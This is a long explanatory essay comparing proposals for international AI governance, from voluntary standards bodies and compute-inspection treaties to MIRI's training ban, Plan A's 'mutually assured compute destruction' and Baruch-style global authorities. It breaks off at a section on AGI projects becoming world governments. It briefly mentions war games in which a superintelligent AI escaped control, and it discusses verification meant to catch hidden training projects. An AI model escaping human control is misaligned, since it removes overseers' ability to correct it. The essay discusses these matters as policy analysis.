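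In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. According to Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China and 28 other countries founded it a year later, with an emphasis on the concerns of developing countries. The US think tank NIPP (2026) describes the substance of the 2025 proposal as familiar and lists international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. A country can accept all of these and still make every final decision itself, so, judging by its announced aims, the organisation is a form of voluntary cooperation.

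NIPP nevertheless objects to the organisation because it believes Beijing would set the rules and the body would rival the British and American institutes. This is a complaint about influence, and China could make a similar one about a testing network it does not belong to. A reader can tell whether the organisation has any power over its members by checking its charter for penalties or a voting rule that can bind a state against its will. The practical risk at this stage is that two groups of countries develop separate tests and neither accepts the other's results.

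### A standards body with trade penalties

Trager's essay, published on 3 December 2026, proposes something stronger. Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, and suggests an international body that sets safety standards. Governments would write the standards into their own laws. The body would certify the countries that meet them and name those that do not, and its members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

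These proposals are modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and finance, especially the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 group of rich democracies created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators do their job, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Banks then become wary, because mishandling a risky client can lead to billions in fines and the loss of their ability to clear dollars, and many stop doing business in blacklisted countries. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards. This is strong evidence that listing changes what governments put into law, but it doesn't show how much listing reduces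 money laundering.

An AI body could start in the same way, with a declaration at a summit, and Trager thinks governments could build it within months. Its standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, oblige companies to accept safety tests by outsiders, and require strict supervision, with a way to stop the process, wherever AI develops its own successors with little human involvement. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked similar measures by difficulty in September 2026. He considered a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses the most feasible, testing before release harder, and limits on the speed of self-improving AI harder still. Trager's standards would touch on all three areas, so a body without a treaty could still demand a great deal.

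The body would rely largely on public records for its checks. It would not need inspectors to learn whether American law requires companies to report AI incidents, for example. Because a law does not show that companies obey it, the body would also collect data from the firms that supply computing power and make agreements with leading developers to share information.

Members would enforce the standards through trade. They could refuse to buy AI products from countries that regulate AI badly and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or advanced models. Trager mentions Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, along with German optics, South Korean memory and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. A country that never joined could lose these supplies too.

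Judged by the seven questions, this proposal only just counts as voluntary cooperation. No treaty would bind a state, no international official would enter a data centre, and members would impose the penalties themselves. But the standard would work much like a licence for a country that could no longer buy advanced chips. Trager's body would be much more coercive than the Paris Call, although neither would rest on a treaty.

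The threat of losing supplies would also put more pressure on some states than on others. The money-laundering rules work because nearly every bank needs dollars, but no single supply gives AI standards similar leverage over the United States. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, against 15% for China. Most of the suppliers on Trager's list are close security partners of the United States, and it is hard to imagine them cutting it off for weak regulation. It is easier to imagine them cutting off China, since Washington already restricts chip sales there. Beijing might therefore see the new body as the old export controls under another name. Trager expects both powers to join, especially if their trading partners do. China's joining is plausible if the same standards visibly apply to American companies.

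Others have proposed similar designs. A Fortune article (May 2026) argued that finance is a better model for governing AI than nuclear arms control, because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Both plans leave enforcement to national governments.

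### The criticism that voluntary work changes little

A government can sign a voluntary declaration without changing its plans. LaForge and Orr consider voluntary promises by companies insufficient, and The Korea Times wants voluntary steps to lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body. The record so far gives these views some support. Joint tests have led to better testing methods, but the reports on them do not describe any government stopping a model because of a result.

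Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, replies that critics are looking for the wrong kind of change. Turobov's project at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents published over a decade by international bodies such as the UN, NATO and the African Union. The researchers expected rival camps but found similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection and cooperation on security. Turobov calls this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose. On transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses approval by officials before anyone uses an AI system, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union asks for explanations that make sense locally. In Turobov's view, each approach lets people examine and challenge an AI decision, so countries can cooperate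 without adopting one another's laws. Because the priorities grew out of shared problems, they should also survive a diplomatic quarrel better than a negotiated deal would.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend the same loose arrangement on practical grounds in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They argue that AI changes too fast for one central body, and that with many overlapping forums, some can fail while others succeed. Their example is the internet, which has no central governing body. They concede that the internet is also a cautionary example, because its early designs lacked security that engineers had to add later.

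The reply works best for harms that stay within a country. If Kenya and Singapore protect citizens from unfair automated decisions by different means, neither suffers from the other's choice. Documents can show that governments share an aim, but not that their different rules protect people equally well. That limit matters more for harms that cross borders. A developer could operate from the country with the weakest rules and release a model that helps people everywhere make weapons. For such harms, equivalence means that each country's rules would actually have stopped the model, and somebody has to check that they would. The aviation treaty's rule on airworthiness certificates already includes a check of this sort. An AI version would need an agreed minimum and tests that give the same result in every country. The joint exercises have begun to develop such tests, and Trager's body would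 set the minimum and decide which countries meet it.

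## What do proposals for binding limits on AI ask of states?

Under Trager's plan, a government that dislikes the standards can ignore them and accept the loss of trade. A government that joins a treaty with binding limits gives up that option while it is a member, and it lets outsiders check that it complies.

### What the atomic agency can and cannot do

Most proposals for binding limits on AI borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the agency responsible for inspecting countries that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each country agrees on inspection terms with the agency, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent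 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Between visits, the agency relies on over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment.

These checks cover only what a country declares, and a country building a bomb in secret would not declare the sites it used. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and question plant operators. By June 2025, 144 states had accepted it. The agency also uses intelligence from governments, such as the satellite images and documents that helped expose Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

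When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 governments. The board can call on the country to fix the breach and report it to the UN Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and suspend the country's privileges as a member, but it has no police or soldiers. The agency doesn't run the world's reactors, which belong to states and companies. The United States had proposed instead, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, that an international body should own the dangerous plants.

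States therefore do the punishing. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times, and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. North Korea left the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, kept their arsenals. A limit on advanced AI would have to bind the leading powers first, because most of the development happens there. In that respect START I, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles, is a closer precedent than the agency.

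### What inspectors would check in a data centre

AI inspectors would mainly count chips, as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things that outsiders can verify now or soon, including the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and inference (running a finished model for users). Inspection is also easier because few companies can make the chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

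Scher and colleagues combine several checks, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares the location, type and number of its chips and how they connect to one another. Inspectors visit and count them. If they also track new chips from the factory, they know how many there should be.
2. Inspectors check whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Network traffic, power use and heat therefore give clues, and slow cables would rule out large training runs altogether.
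3. The operator records what the chips compute. Inspectors choose parts of the record, repeat the calculations on machines they trust and compare the results. A model can give slightly different results on two machines, so inspectors need to know how much difference is innocent.
4. Governments search for chips that nobody declared, using sales records, electricity use, satellite images, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

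A company's secrets are safest when inspectors stay outside its buildings. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a factory gate could weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plant. Meters could similarly monitor a data centre's power and network lines, though Scher and colleagues doubt that these would give enough assurance alone. Chips that report on their own use could eventually reduce the number of visits. Scher and colleagues expect such chips to need another two to five years of development before they could resist secret tampering by a capable state, and want cameras and inspectors inside data centres until then.

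Inspection becomes intrusive when it reaches the content of the work. One proposed agreement would require developers to show officials all their code and data before a medium-sized training run, which might include medical records, trade secrets or classified files. The officials would be supervised, their access would be logged, and they could not take storage devices away, but they could still remember what they had read. This is a greater concern than in nuclear inspections, because even a short description of a new training method might help a rival far more than a count of fuel rods would.

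Military data centres are even harder to monitor. The agreement would allow more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider this unfair. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, outlines workable ways to verify some AI agreements but warns that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles.

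The lower the limit, the further into a country inspectors must reach. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Yet their proposed agreement would cover any cluster with the equivalent of more than 16. Finding clusters that small would take domestic police work, laws that compel owners to report their chips, interviews with technicians, and foreign inspectors overseeing the search.

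### MIRI's two drafts of a training ban

Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The agreement they proposed in November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

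These training thresholds fit the limit on chips. At a realistic pace, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an unsupervised cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The ban would begin below the level of the leading models of 2025, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the ban's threshold. Their owners could keep using them but could train them further with at most 10^23 FLOP.

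MIRI's earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the same thresholds. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, which the later agreement replaces with a smaller technical body under a US-China council. Much of the wording in the two texts is identical, but their clauses on power differ sharply.

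| Clause | Earlier draft treaty | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A conference with one vote per state, and a 15-seat council | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus, so each member has a veto |
| Who approves medium-sized runs | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors on site, in writing; either can refuse |
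| Who orders an inspection at short notice | A majority of the council | The council by consensus |
| Who sees the information | The agency, which shares details of declared runs only if it finds a violation | The technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
| Who punishes | Member states | Member states |
| Who can amend the text | All members; any one can block a change | The council alone |
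| How a state leaves | A year's notice, and surrender or disabling of its large chip clusters | The same |

The draft treaty would create an agency with the powers of a global AI authority. A majority of the agency's council could send inspectors into an American data centre even if the United States voted against it. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have reserved seats on the agency's council but no veto. The agency would also license medium-sized training runs and could order a developer to pause one.

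Under the later agreement, the United States and China could each block any council decision, including a surprise inspection of its own sites or a formal finding that it had cheated. Each would rely on continuous monitoring of declared data centres, full access to the technical body's information, and its own spies to detect cheating by the other. For these two countries, the agreement sets binding limits with inspection, much like START I.

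Scher and colleagues' agreement would place the United States and China under less international authority than the draft treaty would, and give them more power over other countries. Under the agreement, a Japanese company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Japan would have one vote in the draft treaty's conference and could block any amendment, whereas the agreement's council could rewrite the text without Japan's consent. Unlike the draft treaty, the agreement also mentions chips that the council could switch off remotely. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit more members, and argue that its small size reflects who leads in AI and allows quick changes.

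Both drafts rely on their members for enforcement instead of creating a police force. Any member may take "Protective Actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber-attacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, and can target countries that never joined or have left. Except in emergencies, members must try milder measures such as sanctions first. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action. A serious uncertainty in both drafts is whether governments would risk war to enforce a limit on training.

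Members would also have to restrict research into better training methods and better AI chips, because a cap on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, barely enough to require approval. A single invention can save as much computation as two ordinary years of progress, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did. Each government would punish violations at home, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside some organisations.

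These research rules are open to a stronger objection than the chip rules. They would have governments police what scientists study and publish, and an authoritarian government could use them to justify watching its critics. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. They reply that the number of relevant researchers is relatively small, perhaps 5,000 at the top companies, and that the United States has restricted nuclear information since 1946. As for authoritarianism, they think an unregulated race is worse, since it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people.

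The head-count helps detect large teams, but it helps much less with a new approach that a few people could develop on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that such a project would be hard to detect. The comparison with a race will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. Other readers will see the surveillance as a certain burden, imposed to prevent a doubtful danger.

The later agreement softens the research rules. The draft treaty restricted any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and allowed monitoring of researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. The agreement restricts only work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it no longer mentions whereabouts. But the technical body would judge what counts as a material advance, subject to the council's veto.

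The agreement's age is another weakness. Scher and colleagues treated running existing models as fairly safe because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if development continued. Developers have since released far more capable models, so a government that adopted the agreement now would probably have to check what existing models are doing as well as what companies are training.

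### The slowdown deal in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, describes a deal with a less drastic aim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. The plan takes the form of a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview, Kokotajlo sets out its four principles:

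- Governments prevent "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI by automating the research.
- Companies publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, including their methods, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in several countries can catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal collapses, each side loses the computing power it has added since signing.

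Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator above them. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would join later. The public would do much of the inspecting. Data centres would publish logs of their research as it happened, so that scientists, rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, who might miss what a company did between visits or fail to understand what they saw.

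Governments would also control the supply of chips. Under the plan, as described in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*, the two powers would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. The group estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the checks would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

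The remaining 1% could supply a secret project. The group considered a case in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and calculated how much power the project would need and how fast it could progress. Kokotajlo concludes that such a project would lag behind the public ones for at least a couple of years, though it could become dangerous over decades. He argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to get there in a few months, and should be even more worried about the present race. That is a good argument for acting, but it would not protect the deal if a small cluster is enough.

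MIRI would restrict the spread of research that Plan A requires companies to publish. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader warned that open research could give everyone a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. The disagreement is about whether progress depends mainly on chips. If it does, publication does little harm and makes cheating easier to detect. But if a clever method can replace most of the chips, publication could defeat the purpose of the deal.

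### Mutually assured compute destruction

The punishment for breaking the deal is what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. Kokotajlo recommends both of the plan's methods for arranging this. The first is to make new chips that stop working unless they receive regular coded messages from the rival country. The second is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the other's homeland. Their operators would probably wreck the chips before letting the rival have them.

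Without this threat, the deal could make a later race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that computing power would pile up during the slowdown and could speed up AI research if the deal failed. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. The stockpile adds little danger if extinction is already 99% likely without a deal, but a lot if it is 10% likely because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress slow.

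The group puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. Taken at face value, these numbers imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. They are loose guesses, and according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely adoption is. His main evidence that attitudes can shift is a set of about 100 war games. In a good number of them, the players for the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped control.

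Early adoption is harder to imagine. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal if they conclude they cannot catch up, while the United States may be more reluctant than China because it is ahead. So the two governments might never want a deal at the same time.

### What happens when the two powers disagree

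The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A gives governments ways to see and destroy each other's data centres, but no procedure for deciding what companies may do. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after their release, which American regulators consider dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The essay questions why either country would give its rival power over much of its economy when they can settle disputes only in this way. Agreements such as the WTO's exist partly to replace that kind of bargaining with rules.

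One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea, but that even without one, transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present race. This is a fair defence of the plan if governments sign it, but it gives them no reason to sign. A procedure for settling disputes would be hard to add. MIRI's agreement has one, but it works by consensus, so a dispute between the United States and China would still end in bargaining. A rule that could settle the dispute would have to let one of them lose, as the majority votes in MIRI's earlier treaty would.

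The threat to destroy a rival's data centres may be too damaging to carry out, because a government that did so would expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo accepts that if one country pressed ahead and the others thought the outcome would probably be fine, they might let it continue. He wants the damage to be high so that nobody uses the threat over a tariff. But the threat may also be too easy to trigger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that deliberately exposed data centres invite seizure, sabotage or destruction in a false alarm. The essay adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, while experts might argue for weeks over whether an AI project is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI could also gain by destroying both sides' chips. These dangers could all be real at different times, since carrying out the threat would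 do more damage as economies came to depend on AI.

The other main objection is privacy, which concerns citizens more than governments. According to the essay, the plan would place optical taps in data centres and give governments physical access to almost everything people type into AI systems, at a time when most of the economy would run on those systems. The plan sets aside some computing power for services that keep no record of conversations. But by the essay's figures, only about one in a million H100-equivalents would have full protection (100,000, against 100 billion with none). The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the taps by running a strong model on their own machines.

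The plan's author replied that surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. The author also said the plan would still work if it allowed far more private use and dropped the ban on open weights. If so, governments could drop the most intrusive parts and keep the deal. The critic doubts they would, because the threat of destruction deters a country from secretly racing ahead but not from reading its citizens' conversations.

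## Which proposals would give a global body control of AI development?

MIRI's agreement and Plan A would leave data centres with companies and governments, and have outsiders monitor what happens inside. Other proposals would let an international body do the most advanced work itself and forbid everyone else from doing it. By the seven questions, these are proposals for a global AI authority, because the body would own or run the technology. They borrow from a 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy.

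### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the financier Bernard Baruch addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered to have the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an International Atomic Development Authority was fully working. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and only it could research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and generate some power if the Authority licensed them.

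Baruch expected the Authority's ownership of dangerous plants to make inspection easier. If countries ran these plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly supplying a weapons programme. If only the Authority could lawfully run them, any other plant would be a clear violation. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because its staff could not recognise misuse of a science they did not understand.

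Under the Baruch Plan, governments would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch thought that a country could seize one of the international Authority's plants and build a bomb within 12 months, which would leave no time for long debates at the UN. He therefore wanted to suspend the great powers' veto in these cases: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

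The Authority would have governed only atomic energy, so it would not have been a world government. Baruch objected to the veto only on atomic matters and promised little interference with countries' economies. But he also hinted that control might extend further, saying that no country would give up a winning weapon without protection against other weapons and perhaps against war itself, and that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet.

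Most of the plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted that spring. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the report relied instead on spreading the Authority's reactors and factories across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Plan A's idea of building data centres within a rival's reach has a similar purpose.

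Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once, destroy them within three months and punish violators in their own courts, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before any system of control existed. On 30 December the commission voted for Baruch's proposals by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that the vote did not settle the matter, because Moscow still had its veto in the Security Council.

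### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. One cause was the order of the steps. The plan called for an early survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that it would have to show both first. The United States could have collected the information and then walked away. Inspection raised a similar problem, because any scheme open enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival.

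Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted the Baruch Plan very much. Many American officials thought they had years to spare. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling body would in reality be American.

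The fight over the veto mattered less than it seemed to at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, since the only real penalty for a great power would have been the threat of war, which governments can make with or without a vote. For the same reason, rewriting an AI treaty's voting rules may not fix it.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on the history of technology, describes a second plan that failed. Between the wars and during the Second World War, campaigners wanted to put aviation under international control, with an international air force to keep the peace. In both aviation and atomic energy, the larger plans collapsed and governments accepted more modest oversight, in the form of today's civil aviation and atomic agencies.

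Supporters can also take some encouragement from this history. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a plan this radical became the official policy of the country with the most to lose from it, after a terrible war and with the bomb's effects plain to see. AI has caused no disaster like Hiroshima, and private companies were already earning money from it when they made the comparison. They also thought AI was harder to verify and its accident risks harder to grasp. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another and had less directly opposed interests than in 1946.

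### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) applied the monopoly idea to AI out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would ban everyone else's training runs above a set size. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose for its own ban.

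The arrangement would work roughly as follows:

1. Member governments order cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to refuse any run above the limit. Members check one another's enforcement.
2. Members restrict the sale of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out or break the rules.
3. MAGIC's researchers start with models about as strong as the best of 2023 and redesign them so that people can understand them and predict their limits.
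4. The researchers build something more capable only after showing that the current system is safe. If they cannot show it, they stop and wait for new evidence.
5. MAGIC shares the benefits among members, beginning with scientific results such as medical discoveries.

The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, a ban on similar work after they left, and possible prison sentences for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a host because it has good relations with the United States and China.

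The paper describes a conflict between secrecy and fairness. The ban works better the more countries join it, but each additional nationality in the laboratory adds a risk of leaks. It therefore proposes that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the research. A small country might then forbid its own companies to train advanced models while having no scientist in the laboratory. The paper gives no rule for choosing the laboratory's leaders or for outvoting a member, so it is not yet clear how much control an ordinary member would have.

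The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be a global AI authority because it would run all of the most advanced AI development, although it would have no troops and would leave enforcement to its members. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside and present MAGIC as one possible scenario. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then turning those bans into a treaty.

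Two difficulties have grown since 2023. Companies now have models far stronger than the ones MAGIC was meant to start with, so the laboratory would have to take over their work or start well behind the firms it replaced. The ban, like MIRI's, would also weaken as training methods improve. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep lowering the limit, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

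### Later plans for a global authority

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, argued for it more firmly in *Taking control* (2023), written with Akash Wasil. The paper urges governments to create MAGIC as the world's only AGI project and protect it with a global cap on computing power. Miotti's later work puts a ban on superintelligence first. *A Narrow Path*, from the same circle, would prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, build a stable international system, and only then pursue transformative AI under human control. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) calls for a treaty against building superintelligence at all.

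A ban can also lead to a monopoly later. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one of the conditions for ending MIRI's agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which compares ways of relaxing such limits, assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original restrictions. It concludes that the project could allow more democratic development and more safety work, but would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any single member state. A government signing a ban should therefore ask what would replace it.

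*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) proposes giving a global agency control of AGI after someone has built it. According to the Global Governance Institute's summary, the UN, the engineering association IEEE, and a coalition of governments and companies would jointly support the agency. The AGI would follow an "open agency" design, which Bullock considers more transparent and controllable than a single unified agent. Bullock finds significant plausible benefits and "immense challenges". Involving companies from the start is sensible because they own most of the technology, but it would also give them a role in controlling themselves.

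Guerreschi's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* openly advocates a "Baruch Plan for AI". Guerreschi blames the original plan's failure on the need to satisfy all five veto powers, and would have an open assembly of governments write the treaty instead. An assembly could write a treaty but could not make the United States or China sign it, and the 1946 plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union were unwilling to agree. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, draws a better lesson: countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve humanity. But it also calls the surrender of power in arms control "largely symbolic". American officials in 1946 did not consider giving up the bomb symbolic, because they counted on it to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe.

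### Bostrom's singleton and the vulnerable world

Much of the theory behind these plans comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose arguments are more conditional than the support for world government that both supporters and critics often attribute to him. His 2006 essay *What Is a Singleton?* defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, whether or not it used its power well.

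A singleton could end arms races and solve problems that rival states cannot, but if it were bad, no outside power could correct it. Bostrom described both the benefits and the danger, and used the concept mainly to classify possible futures.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) comes closer to a case for global power. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. One person in a million wanting mass murder would have been enough to destroy cities, and no government could have taken the knowledge back.

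Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to stop crimes before they happen, the world has a limited ability to make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives, with a few willing to destroy on a huge scale. The remedy depends on the type of threat. If small groups can cause mass destruction, every country needs extremely effective preventive policing. If governments gain by striking first, or each does a little harm that adds up to a catastrophe, the world needs global governance strong enough to make states keep agreements against their own interests.

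Bostrom illustrated preventive policing with a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers screen the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He used the example to show that such surveillance was becoming technically feasible and affordable, and warned that despots could abuse it, though readers have often taken it for a recommendation. He argued that nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. Even if it were true, it would be one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which people would have to weigh against the dangers of both.

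Bostrom's later paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a different approach for AI, in which companies build AGI under a framework set by their government, with shareholders around the world and some protection against expropriation. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but argues that it is more practical than prominent alternatives and better suited to the interests of those involved. The model would spread ownership without creating a global authority, although people with no money to invest would still depend on governments for a share of the gains.

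### How an AGI project could become a world government

Nobody has to propose a world government for one to appear. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first successful AGI project might become one in practice. The argument has five steps:

1. A company, a country or a group of countries builds AGI, and can make it follow the goals they choose.
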